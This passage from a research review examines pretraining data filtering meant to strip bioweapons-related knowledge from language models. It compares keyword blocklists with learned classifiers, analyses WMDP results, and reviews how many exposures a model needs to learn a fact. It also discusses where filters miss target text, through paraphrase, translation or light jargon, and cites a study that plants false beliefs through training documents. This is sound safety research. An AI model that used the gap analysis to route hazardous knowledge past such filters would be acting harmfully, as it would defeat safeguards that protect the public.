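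Influence estimates can also work well for choosing which tokens to filter. *Bergson* (2026) fine-tuned one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on text that included biosecurity material and estimated how much each token contributed to the model's performance on biosecurity questions. Filtering tokens by these estimates raised the model's loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random filtering. This was also a fine-tuning experiment, so it isn't direct evidence about pretraining. The result is still relevant to a weakness that Rathi and Radford acknowledge in their own approach. Their classifier finds tokens that are about medicine, but the aim is to remove tokens that make a model better at medicine. Some of those may not look medical, so a topic classifier would miss them at any threshold.

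### Whether tightening pays less or more as it goes on

Whether tightening the threshold brings diminishing returns depends on how the return is measured. In the table above, tightening from the best F1 to the 20% cut removes another 9% of the corpus and catches only 14% of the medical documents. About six sevenths of the extra text removed is not medical. Measured as medical text caught per page removed, returns clearly diminish.

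If a model's knowledge depends on the ratio by which residual text shrinks, as the power law suggests, returns to stricter filtering were still rising when 20% of the corpus was removed. Raising the share removed from 5% to 11% divides the residual text by about three, and raising it from 11% to 20% divides it by about fifteen. Each additional percentage point removed shrinks the residual by roughly a fifth in the first step and about a quarter in the second. Returns would have to fall eventually, once the only medical documents left are ones the classifier confidently scores as harmless.

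Three measurements would settle the matter, and no published sweep combines them. The first is recall at every threshold, checked by people on a random sample of documents, so that loss can be plotted against residual text instead of the share removed. Chen and colleagues, for instance, compared harmful with harmless knowledge across thresholds for weapons text but did not measure the residual text. The second would vary false positives and false negatives separately, since flipping labels at random changes both at once. Shilov and colleagues did this on a small scale with children's stories, treating Spanish as the target and English as the retained domain, and training filtered models over a grid of true-positive and false-positive rates. The third would push the error rate far below 11% to see where the power law stops, which is possible in such a corpus because the experimenter knows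 the label of every story.

The last measurement is the compute needed to restore the filtered knowledge, at several model sizes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design for models trained on protein sequences, varying both model size and filtering level and measuring how much fine-tuning compute restores the lost capability. In text models, the shape of the resulting curve would distinguish the rival views. If the slowdown grows by the same factor each time the residual text halves, down to a few hundred documents, then there is no critical number of remaining documents, and every improvement in recall helps. If the curve climbs late and steeply, as the count view predicts, most of the thresholds in these sweeps were too loose to matter. If it climbs and then flattens, the model is learning the subject from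 text the filter was right to keep.

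## Keyword blocklists compared with learned classifiers

A developer can make a filter strict by lowering a classifier's threshold or by removing every document that contains certain keywords. A keyword blocklist runs on ordinary processors, and anyone can check why it removed a document, but it ignores context. A learned classifier should be able to tell a virology protocol from a news story about a pandemic, but it needs more computation and its errors are harder to predict.

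Two groups have tested these options by training language models on text filtered to remove weapons-related science. O'Brien and colleagues compared a blocklist with the same blocklist followed by a classifier. Chen and colleagues started from a classifier and added either keyword matching or another classifier. Neither group compared a blocklist alone with a classifier alone, so the evidence on which is better is indirect.

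### How the two-stage filter works

O'Brien and colleagues built the blocklist from a labelled set of 24,453 papers containing knowledge related to biological threats, which the creators of the WMDP benchmark had collected. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, extract technical terms from 15,231 of these papers and then check each term for relevance to biological risk. To remove terms that were too common in general biology, they kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the threat-related papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, such as "viral assembly", "coronaviruses" and "phage library", and the filter flags any document that contains at least two of them.

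The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The documents with expert labels were almost all scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on papers might miss the same knowledge in a lecture or an exam. The training set therefore also included papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and web pages that Llama had labelled. About 37% of the final training documents were originals with expert labels, 32% were rewritten versions and 30% were web pages. The classifier scores a long document in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

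The classifier scores only the documents that the blocklist flags, so the two-stage filter can remove fewer documents than the blocklist alone but never more. Target documents with fewer than two listed terms stay in the corpus under either method.

The filter had two stages to save compute. Building and running it took 0.83% of the compute used to train the model, and about half of that went to generating the rewritten papers. Based on the same figures, scoring every pretraining document with the classifier would have taken roughly 2.6% of the training compute, assuming flagged documents were about as long as the rest. Filtering with a classifier alone was probably feasible, but it was not tested.

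### Precision and recall of the blocklist

O'Brien and colleagues measured the blocklist on two sets of labelled documents. One consists of papers and their rewritten versions, and the other adds 7,664 web pages. Recall was 98% on both, but precision was 58% on the papers and 44% on the broader set. Precision changes with the mix of documents because

precision = s × r ÷ (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the share of documents that are on target, r is recall, and f is the share of off-target documents that the filter removes by mistake. The published counts are enough to work out s and f for both test sets, and to estimate them for the pretraining corpus:

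| Documents | On target (s) | Off-target documents removed (f) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewritten papers | 43% | 53% | 58% | 98% |
| The same plus web pages | 36% | 69% | 44% | 98% |
| Pretraining corpus (estimate) | about 1% | about 7.5% | about 11% | unknown |

The fall from 58% to 44% is largely due to how the web pages were chosen. All 7,664 came from pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so it was bound to remove every one. Llama labelled only 1,027 of them as on target, so the web pages added 1,027 correct removals and 6,637 mistaken ones.

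The corpus estimate uses all of the roughly 75,000 flagged web pages that Llama labelled, of which about 11% were on target. If those pages are typical, the blocklist removed 34.5 million pretraining documents, of which about 3.9 million (about 1% of the corpus) were on target. The true figure may be lower, since the prompt told Llama to count borderline documents as on target. The blocklist wrongly flags a much smaller share of off-target web pages than of off-target biology papers, but there are so many off-target web pages that they still make up most of what it removes.

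The 98% recall is weaker evidence than it looks. The web pages in the test could not lower it, because they were selected for having been flagged by the blocklist. The papers were also easy to catch, because they came from the same collection as those that supplied the blocklist's terms, and the prompts for rewriting them as articles and lectures asked for all technical terminology to stay. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure recall on the pretraining corpus, where labelling enough documents would have been very laborious. About 80,000 target documents got through if recall there was also 98%, and about 440,000 if it was 90%.

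### Four combinations of filters

The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mix in a final stage called annealing. Half of the annealing text was web pages and nearly a quarter was academic papers. Either filter can be used in either stage, which gives four combinations.

The names of these combinations are confusing. In the paper's main text, the "strong filter" is the blocklist alone in both stages, and the "weak filter" is a hybrid that adds the classifier only during annealing. But one released model, called an end-to-end weak filter, uses the classifier in both stages. The table below therefore describes each filter by what it does.

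O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP biology questions in two formats. The multiple-choice test uses the 868 questions left after they removed those that three language models could all answer from the options alone. In the cloze test, which has 1,076 questions, the model sees each question without the options, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to the four answers, adjusted for length. Guessing gets 25% on both tests, and the corrected scores adjust for this as before. The model in the last row is not in the paper's grid. Its scores come from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a web page that accompanies the released models.

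| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | Corrected multiple choice | Corrected cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 1 | 1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 0.58 | −0.05 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist, then classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Blocklist, then classifier | Blocklist, then classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 0.57 | 0.07 |
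| Blocklist, then classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 38.02% | 29.37% | 0.72 | 0.39 |

All four combinations in the paper's grid removed much of the measured knowledge, but the differences between them are too small to rank them. Given the number of questions, a score has a standard error of about 1.6 points on the multiple-choice test, where the largest gap between the four is 2.8 points, and about 1.3 on the cloze test, where the largest gap is 2.3. The hybrid with the best multiple-choice result also has the worst cloze result, as one would expect if the order were mostly noise. Each row is also a single trained model, so the table can't show how much scores vary between training runs.

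EleutherAI also gives scores from before annealing, which make a cleaner comparison because each model had been through only one filter. With the blocklist alone, the model scored 33.3% on multiple choice and 25.7% on cloze. With the classifier added, it scored 33.5% and 24.7%. Adding the classifier made no detectable difference to what the model knew about the target domain.

During annealing, the blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents, but the classifier cleared nearly half of them, so the two-stage filter removed only 4.96%. If the retained documents carried useful knowledge, models trained on them should score higher on general benchmarks, and O'Brien and colleagues did find slightly higher scores. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, both models whose annealing text went through the blocklist alone scored about 43.2%. Those whose annealing text also went through the classifier scored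 43.9% and 44.8%, close to the unfiltered model's 44.9%.

Before annealing, however, the blocklist model scored higher on MMLU (43.5%) than the two-stage model (41.0%), although the two-stage model had lost less text. Gaps of a point or two on these tests evidently appear and disappear for reasons unrelated to the filter. Keeping more text is still an advantage, since a developer may want it for purposes these tests don't cover, but the experiment doesn't show that doing so made the models more capable.

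### A threshold of 0.0105 or 0.5

The classifier scores each document from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes only documents that the classifier rates as more likely on target than not. O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105 in the two-stage filters of their grid, so a score just above 0.01 was enough to remove a document.

The model in the last row of the table used a threshold of 0.5 in both stages, which removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents. This filter removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the blocklist alone, but still produced about two thirds of the drop on multiple choice and three fifths of the drop on cloze. The documents the classifier was most confident about evidently accounted for much of what the models would have learned.

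The filter removed 0.94% of the corpus, almost the same as the estimated share that was on target. It could still have missed some target documents, because each document it removed by mistake leaves one more target document in the corpus than a perfect filter removing the same number would. If its precision were 90%, which is only a guess, about half a million target documents would have remained.

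Lowering the threshold to 0.0105 took the corrected cloze score from 0.39 to 0.07. The difference in accuracy is 3.6 points, nearly twice its standard error, so it is probably real. This fits the graded view, in which each step in strictness removes more of the capability, and counts against the strongest form of the count view. The strict filters probably left at least tens of thousands of target documents in the corpus, yet the models scored about as well as guessing on the cloze test. That many documents were not enough to restore measurable knowledge of a broad subject in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, at least in that format.

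### Why the two tests disagree

The filtered models that score at chance on the cloze test keep at least half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance on the multiple-choice test. Either the cloze test misses some of what these models learned, or they can score above chance on the multiple-choice test without having learned the material.

Shortcuts explain at least part of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues identified guessable questions by giving three language models only the answer options. The models answered 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the full set of 1,273 questions correctly. The 868-question subset leaves out only the 405 that all three got right.

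This keeps every question that only one or two of the models could guess. The best of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, got about 696 of the original questions right, so it must have got about 291 of the remaining 868 right, or 34%. The other two got 27% and 29%. A filtered model that scores 34% to 37% is therefore doing little better than Llama did without reading the questions. If 34% were the real floor, the corrected multiple-choice score for the blocklist in both stages would be 0.2 instead of 0.58. The floor is probably lower for the smaller models in the experiment, which would have been worse at guessing, so the true score is likely between 0.2 and 0.58.

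Removing the 405 questions also discards some evidence. On those questions, the unfiltered model scored 73%, the model with the blocklist in both stages scored 49%, and the hybrid scored 57%. If exploiting the shortcuts took no biology, filtering out biology should not have lowered the scores so much. A model can probably guess some answers by recognising which option is a true statement, and that takes knowledge.

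The choice of questions affects which filter looks better. The blocklist in both stages suppressed knowledge slightly better than the hybrid on the full set (39.9% against 41.2%) but slightly worse on the 868-question subset (34.7% against 33.9%).

Lack of practice with exams does not explain the gap between the unfiltered model and the hybrid. The filter might have removed exam-style documents and left the hybrid unused to the format, so O'Brien and colleagues trained both models further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them barely changed.

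### Chen and colleagues' comparison

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to begin with and compared five kinds of filter, some in more than one version:

- a small language model that they fine-tuned on examples of harmful and harmless text
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, following a written description of prohibited content
- a "holdout loss" method, which flags a document if a model specialised in weapons text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does
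- FastText, a very cheap classifier that learns weights for individual words and pairs of adjacent words
- named-entity matching, which measures how densely a document mentions names on a list of things that warrant caution

They tested every method except named-entity matching on documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harmless documents were its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version of the model without the usual refusal training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the written description scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned small model at 0.94. Telling apart answers to two sets of exam questions is a narrower task than finding weapons text on the web, and the test may have favoured Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it wrote the documents it was classifying.

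The larger model was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the small one as the main filter. They trained models on text filtered by the small classifier alone, by the small classifier plus named-entity matching, and by the small classifier followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared the models' knowledge of weapons with their knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology at a range of thresholds.

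Named-entity matching brought no consistent gain. When a developer removes every document that either of two filters flags, the combined recall is

combined recall = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂)

if their misses are unrelated. Two filters with 90% recall would together catch 99%. The gain vanishes if they miss the same documents, or if one of them already catches everything that the other does. Chen and colleagues suspect that the classifier already caught most of the documents containing names on their list.

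Adding the larger model as a second step clearly failed to remove the weapons knowledge, even though that step had the best F1 of any method. Measured knowledge rose slightly, but this may be noise, because the margin of 0.4 points on each accuracy amounts to about 0.07 on the chance-corrected score. Chen and colleagues suggest that, besides the mismatch between real and synthetic documents, the cause may be that harm is too subtle to define in a written description, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples.

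If a filter removes only the documents that both steps flag, the second step can't raise recall. When the two steps' misses are independent, their recalls multiply, so two steps with 90% recall each would together catch 81%. O'Brien and colleagues also used a second step, but avoided most of this loss by training it on labelled examples and setting its threshold so low that it kept only documents it rated as almost certainly harmless. When they raised the threshold to 0.5, the filter left considerably more knowledge behind. A threshold chosen to maximize F1 will usually be too lenient for this purpose.

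Filtering with the small classifier alone, at a threshold of 0.939, lowered accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a 33% reduction after correcting for chance. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in prose, code, maths, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology at this threshold. They don't report what share of the corpus the classifier removed, so we can't say whether it was a stricter filter than the blocklist.

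The result is also hard to compare with the others because the unfiltered model scored so low on the biology questions, well below the 46% that choosing the longest answer gets. A model that scores only a few points above guessing can show only a small drop, and a larger model trained on the same filtered text might have shown a larger or smaller one.

### What each method tends to miss

A blocklist misses text that covers the subject in other words, such as a description of a laboratory technique that avoids its technical name, or a document about a virus strain that scientists named after the list was made. A misspelled entry can also cause a miss. One of the terms that O'Brien and colleagues print from their list is "haemophagocytic lymphohistocytosis", which lacks a letter, so an exact match on that entry would not find the correct spelling. The list may contain the correct version too,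 and a paper on that disease would probably contain other listed terms. The blocklist does well on papers because they are dense with jargon. It is more likely to miss a forum post or a lay explanation that uses little jargon.

Dropping terms that are common in general biology makes the filter more precise, but also less likely to catch dangerous knowledge written in ordinary biological vocabulary.

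How a blocklist counts terms also matters. O'Brien and colleagues flag any document with two listed terms, however long it is, so a long report on the economic effects of COVID-19 can easily be flagged. Chen and colleagues instead measure the density of names, which is less biased against long documents but could miss one dangerous paragraph in a long harmless article. Scoring documents in chunks, as ModernBERT does, reduces this problem, and filtering individual tokens avoids it.

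Learned classifiers can recognise a paraphrase, but they tend to miss documents unlike their training examples. A classifier trained only on papers might miss transcripts, chat logs or fiction. Their errors are also harder to foresee. At a threshold of 0.0105, the classifier removed an article about oil prices, an encyclopaedia entry on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a programming question about how to make software hard to reverse-engineer. The first two mention a pandemic, which may explain their removal, but the programming question has nothing to do with biology. At such a low threshold, a document needs only a small score to be removed.

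FastText, which weighs words and pairs of words, has some of the weaknesses of both approaches. It learns its vocabulary from examples, so nobody has to write a list, but it can't use the wider context of a sentence. The holdout-loss method measures how predictable the whole text is and might catch a paraphrase, but only on subjects that the specialised model was trained on.

No published figure shows how either filter performs on languages other than English. O'Brien and colleagues used an English corpus, trained their classifier on English examples and drew their blocklist from English sources. English terms would rarely match in a Chinese document, though Latin species names and strain codes might. The classifier seems to have made the opposite error, removing harmless text. Many of the annealing documents were translation exercises, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the classifier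 removed some of them, including one about drought monitoring, because the languages were unfamiliar. A model trained on many languages could learn the target domain in one and answer questions about it in another, so this is a serious gap in the evidence for most large developers.

All of these results come from weapons-related science, mostly biology, where rare technical words identify much of the dangerous text. These conditions are close to ideal for a blocklist. In a subject without a distinctive vocabulary, a blocklist would either miss most of the text or remove a large part of the corpus, and a learned classifier should have a greater advantage, though neither experiment tested this.

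### What would settle the comparison

The most direct test would run three filters over the same corpus: a blocklist, a classifier, and the two in sequence. Each would remove the same share of the text, so differences between the models trained on the filtered text would come from which documents each filter chose. By the estimate above, the compute needed to score the whole corpus with a small classifier is now too small to be a good reason for leaving the classifier out.

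Comparing the filters also requires measuring recall on real documents, including those that neither filter flagged. If the blocklist missed 80,000 target documents, only about one in 4,700 of the documents it kept would be on target, and finding twenty would require labelling a random sample of about 94,000. It would take less labelling to sample heavily from documents that contain exactly one listed term, or that a classifier run over the whole corpus scores highly, and then weight the results by how common such documents are. A smaller random sample of the rest would still be necessary, because some target documents will be missed by every filter.

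A separate test set could measure the typical misses individually. It would present the same target knowledge in a technical paper, a paraphrase without jargon, a translation, and a document that uses only recently coined terms, with recall reported for each. O'Brien and colleagues already had several kinds of rewritten papers, but they report a single recall figure for all of them, and their rewriting prompts kept the jargon in.

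Finally, the tests would need more questions, and the training runs would need to be repeated. Reliably detecting a one-point difference between two models would take roughly 15,000 questions if their errors were unrelated, but these experiments used 868 and 1,076. Each full training run took about five days on 128 graphics processors, and the project's pretraining runs fell under a $476,000 compute contract, so repeating every condition several times at that size would be expensive. Smaller models would be cheaper, and differences between them could be measured by loss instead of exam questions, as Rathi and Radford did, though a ranking of filters on small models might not hold for large ones.

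## How many exposures a model needs to learn a fact

O'Brien and colleagues' strict filters probably missed tens of thousands of target documents. Those documents may have stated each fact only a few times, which would help explain why the models learned so little from them. Whether a few exposures are enough depends on how well a model learns a single fact at each number of exposures.

Researchers measure this curve in two ways. They can invent facts, plant each one in the corpus a known number of times, and test the trained model. They can also take real facts, estimate how often the corpus states each one, and check which of them the model knows. Planting gives exact counts and shows cause and effect, but the facts are simple and artificial. Counting works on real text and on models that others have trained, but the counts are estimates, and common facts differ from rare ones in more than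 their frequency.

### Planting invented facts

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model that reads a fact in one language also knows it in another. They first had to measure how quickly a model learns a fact in a single language.

Gaber and colleagues created 2,048 facts about made-up entities, such as that "Arqous" is a spice extracted from celery stalks. For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 documents of about 20 tokens each, in the style of blog posts, adverts, news items and forum replies. The researchers mixed these at random into the training text of models with 360 million parameters, which train on about 7.2 billion tokens, and then tested each fact with five new four-choice questions.

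Models that had never seen the facts got 34% of the questions right, so some of the answers were guessable. Accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at about 96% near 1,000 exposures. Three hundred of these documents contain roughly 6,000 tokens, less than a millionth of the training text.

The curve is roughly logarithmic:

accuracy = b + a × ln(n + 1)

where n is the number of exposures, b is the accuracy with no exposures, and a sets how fast accuracy rises. If we draw this curve through 34% at zero exposures and 96% at 1,000, a is about 9 percentage points. Accuracy would then be about 61% after 20 exposures, 75% after 100 and 85% after 300. (These three values come from the formula, not from measurements.) Beyond the first few exposures, each doubling adds about six points, so going from 50 to 100 helps as much as going from 500 to 1,000. The formula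 has to fail eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

This curve gives some support to both the graded view and the count view. It falls only about 11 points when a fact's exposures drop from 1,000 to 300, then about 51 points when they drop from 300 to zero, which is the late, steep drop that the count view predicts. But the curve has no threshold below which learning stops, and each halving of exposures lowers it by about the same amount until very few remain, as the graded view predicts.

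Gaber and colleagues also planted the same numbers of exposures for models with 7 billion parameters, which trained on about 140 billion tokens. The planted documents' share of the corpus was about 19 times smaller, but the models still learned the facts. This suggests that the number of exposures matters more than their share of the corpus for facts too, although the models' larger size may have made up for some of the dilution.

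The exact numbers depend on the facts. A second set, about invented people with common names, gave a much flatter curve, rising from 60% with no exposures to a plateau of about 87%. Gaber and colleagues suspect that the names overlapped with those of real people, or that the questions were poorly made. Repetition may also partly explain the plateau near 1,000 exposures. Each fact had at most 300 documents, so a model exposed to a fact 1,000 times must have trained on each document more than three times on average, and a repeated document probably teaches less than a new one.

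The method goes back to Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people in their *Physics of Language Models* papers. In the 2025 paper on how much knowledge a model can store, they reported near-perfect memorisation after 1,000 exposures. Gaber and colleagues see their own curve as confirming this in more natural text. But Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies followed a fixed structure, and we can infer little from near-perfect memorisation at 1,000 exposures about the smallest number that teaches a model anything.

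### What varied wording adds

Allen-Zhu and Li found in 2024 that a model needs to see a fact in several wordings before it can use the fact flexibly, and that five versions were enough in their biographies. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews this line of work and describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned to answer questions could recall a fact only if they had seen it in several sentence templates during pretraining. More variety improved recall markedly.

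The likely reason is that a model can reduce its loss on a repeated sentence by memorising the sequence of words. It then produces the fact only when a prompt resembles that sentence. If every document words the fact differently, the documents share only the link between the entity and its attribute, so the model reduces its loss by learning that link.

Exposures therefore differ in how much they teach. Twenty copies of one page that a filter missed should teach less than twenty different pages, even though both count as twenty exposures. Duplicated residual text is thus somewhat less worrying than its raw count suggests, as is residual text that a developer repeats because the corpus has run short.

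Translation is an extreme case because a translated fact may share no tokens with the original. Gaber and colleagues trained models on English and Arabic and estimated how much reading a fact in one language helped a model answer questions in the other. Averaged over both directions, it helped the 360-million-parameter model 0.9% as much as reading the fact in the language of the question, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The figure for the 7-billion-parameter model was 5.9%, but an alternative estimate that allows for the logarithmic curve put it below 0.1%. These results suggest that foreign-language text that an English filter misses would teach a model few facts it could state in English. However, Gaber and colleagues deliberately wrote entity names in each language's own script. Text in other languages often keeps Latin species names and chemical formulas unchanged,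 which could let more knowledge transfer.

The timing of exposures can also matter. *Facts in Stats* summarises an experiment in which researchers planted fictional facts partway through pretraining and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Knowledge built up in many small steps and decayed unless the model was trained on the fact again. Gaber and colleagues tested their models at the end of training, after exposures scattered randomly throughout, so their curve already includes forgetting. Fewer residual documents might be enough to teach a fact if they came late in training.

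### Counting facts in a real corpus

Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, showed that models answer questions more accurately when the relevant entities are more common in the training text. They estimated exposures from how often the entities appeared and found much slower learning than in planting experiments.

Later studies count co-occurrences, the passages where a fact's subject and object appear together. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, these are the passages that contain both "Paris" and "France".

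Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models with 172 million to 432 million parameters on the same 5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and counted the sentences that contained both halves of each fact. To test a fact, they had each model rank statements such as "The capital of Uganda is ..." completed with different answers. The models got 26% to 33% of facts right when there were fewer than 1,024 matching sentences, and 79% to 89% when there were more.

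Larger models did better on the rare facts but not consistently on the common ones. Architecture mattered too. A Llama model with 208 million parameters slightly outscored a GPT-2 model with 355 million on rare facts.

Christoph and colleagues fitted a power law to these results:

probability of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 ÷ (1 + x)^α

where x is the number of matching sentences and α measures how efficiently a model learns. Their best model had an α of 0.12, so each doubling of x reduces its error rate by about 8%. The formula gives 49% accuracy at 100 matches and 62% at 1,000, a far slower rise than in the planting experiment. It fits common facts poorly, since it would need over two million matches to reach the 85% that this model scored on facts with at least 1,024.

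Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They counted the pretraining documents that contained both the subject and the object of each fact, and had the model write out its answers. The probability of a correct answer rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of documents, with a correlation of 0.93.

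For English, a cut-off of 108 documents best separated the facts the model knew from those it didn't, and it classified 82% of facts correctly. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so assuming it knew every fact would have been nearly as accurate. Going by the published figures, only about 40 of the English facts fell below the cut-off, too few to treat 108 as a minimum.

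The best cut-off was 19 documents for French and 12 for Spanish, probably because the model had learned many of those facts from English. Liu and colleagues found that such transfer between languages was limited and mostly involved named entities, which are often spelled the same in both languages. This fits with Gaber and colleagues' result, since the entity names in their study were never spelled the same in both languages.

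Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked how often facts must appear before a model stores them in a simple form called a linear representation. For example, one fixed transformation might take the model's internal representation of any country to that of its capital. To test for this, they used the transformation to edit a subject's representation and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended. Editing the representation of Miles Davis, for instance, might make the model answer that he plays the guitar. They considered the linear representation nearly perfect when more than 90% of edits worked.

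Across 24 kinds of fact, the representation was consistently this good once the subjects and objects co-occurred an average of about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and 4,000 times for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo. The larger models needed fewer co-occurrences, but Merullo and colleagues warn that three models are too few to establish an effect of size. GPT-J also trained on a different corpus.

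These counts are often far higher than a model needs to answer correctly. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet the larger OLMo named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five worked examples. Only 44% of edits worked for those facts, so the model could evidently give most of the answers without storing them in the simple form.

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | What counts as one exposure | Test | Result |
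|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaber and colleagues | 360 million (for the curve) | A planted paraphrase | Four-choice questions | 34% at zero, levelling off at about 96% near 1,000 |
| Christoph and colleagues | 432 million | A sentence with both subject and object | Ranking possible answers | 26–33% below 1,024, 79–89% above |
| Liu and colleagues | 7 billion | A document with both | Written answer | Best cut-off for English at 108 |
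| Merullo and colleagues | 7 billion | A training sequence with both (a document for GPT-J) | Editing internal representations | Reliable above 1,000 to 4,000, depending on the model |

### Why co-occurrence counts overstate exposures

A hotel listing or an article about a football match can mention Paris and France without stating that Paris is the capital of France. Christoph and colleagues accept that their method counts such mentions, and Gaber and colleagues suggest that overcounting may be one reason learning looks slower in real corpora.

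The formula shows what overcounting does to the curve. Suppose only a share q of the matches actually state the fact. Then m matches contain q × m exposures and, ignoring the 1 in the formula, which hardly matters for large counts,

accuracy = b + a × ln(q × m) = (b + a × ln q) + a × ln m

If only a fraction q of matches state the fact, the curve keeps its slope but shifts, so reaching a given accuracy appears to take 1/q times as many exposures as it really does. For example, if one match in ten states the fact, an apparent requirement of 1,000 exposures is really 100. In practice q varies between facts, which also makes the curve look flatter.

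Overcounting is probably worst for famous entities, which appear together for many reasons. A page that mentions an obscure star and its constellation is probably describing where the star is, so nearly every match would be a real exposure. This may partly explain why 21 co-occurrences were enough for constellations. Some stars are also named after their constellation, as Alpha Centauri is, which would make the answer easy to guess. Facts about rare organisms or compounds may resemble the constellations more than the capitals. If so, thresholds of a thousand or more would be badly misleading for setting a filter.

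Counts can also be too low, because a text may refer to an entity as "it" or by a name the search doesn't recognise, or split a fact across two sentences. A model can also work out one fact from others or make an educated guess.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested whether the matched documents are what teach a model a fact. They took a saved copy of a partly trained model, altered documents matching the facts they were studying in the next stretch of training data, and trained the model on that stretch again. Their results support the link between co-occurrence and what a model knows, but they conclude that existing methods of finding the relevant documents don't fully explain a model's abilities. A developer who removed every matched document could therefore still leave text that helps teach the fact.

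### Frequency and abstract concepts

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* that frequency did not predict learning for 1,270 more abstract concepts, such as "concise wording". One model labelled texts according to a concept, and a second model had to work out the rule from the labelled examples. They tested this across 14 models of different capability, then compared the capability level at which models began to communicate each concept successfully with how common the words in its name are in Dolma, a large public corpus. The correlation was 0.03, and its margin of error included zero.

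This is weaker evidence against the fact studies than it appears. The study measured how capable a model must be to grasp a concept, not how early in training it does so. The words in these names also typically appear around a million times, so a curve that levels off near 1,000 would already be flat. And counting words like "active" and "voice" gives little indication of how often a corpus explains the active voice, as Spangher and colleagues acknowledge. Their result does show that word frequency is a poor measure of exposure for a subject without distinctive names.

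### Recognising, recalling and using a fact

The studies test different abilities, which probably take different numbers of exposures. A model answering a four-choice question only has to find celery slightly more likely than carrot, so even a faint association may be enough. Recalling the fact, as in Liu and colleagues' test, requires the model to produce the answer itself. Using the fact requires applying it in a new situation or combining it with other facts.

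*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares ways of teaching facts to models with 4 and 8 billion parameters through further training. Models trained on repeated statements of a fact often gave roughly the right answer but not the exact one, and their accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. Models trained on varied examples did better under strict marking on questions that required them to apply a fact, combine it with another or reason about a hypothetical case.

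A model may also be able to repeat a claim without treating it as true. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers further trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents asserting 40 false facts, then measured how often it treated them as true. The rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. It levels off, as in the planting experiment, but at a much lower level. One reason could be that the false claims conflicted with what the model had learned in pretraining, a conflict that would not arise with a true fact that a filter missed.

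A curve from four-choice questions probably understates how many exposures a model needs before it can help someone with a weapon, because the model must be able to use what it knows. None of these studies used hazardous facts, and a model may need more exposures to learn a laboratory procedure with many steps than to learn a simple fact such as the source of a spice.

### What would settle a per-fact minimum

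A logarithmic curve has no natural minimum number of exposures, so researchers would first have to define one. A workable definition is the smallest number that makes a model detectably better on a stated test than a model that has never seen the fact.

Finding how many exposures a model needs requires testing very small numbers, such as one, two, five and ten. Gaber and colleagues' main experiments went straight from zero to 20, and because they planted documents at random, facts meant to appear 20 times typically missed that target by about five. At lower counts, an experimenter would need to plant each fact exactly the intended number of times. Detecting a two-percentage-point improvement from a baseline of about 34% would also take roughly 9,000 independent questions at each exposure count, close to the 10,240 in Gaber and colleagues' entire set.

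The experiment should vary wording separately from the number of exposures, for instance by comparing 20 copies of one document with 20 different documents. It should also lengthen the corpus while keeping the number of exposures and the model size fixed, to separate the effect of that number from the effect of the fact's share of the corpus. It would need to test recognition, recall and use of each fact, and some of the facts should be procedures with several steps.

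For real corpora, people could read a random sample of the matches for each kind of fact and record how many state the fact. Researchers could use the resulting estimate of q to convert co-occurrence counts into exposures and plot them alongside the planted facts. If the two curves agreed, a developer could use counts from an existing corpus to estimate how much a model would learn from the text that a filter leaves behind. If they still disagreed, something other than miscounting must make planted facts easier to learn.

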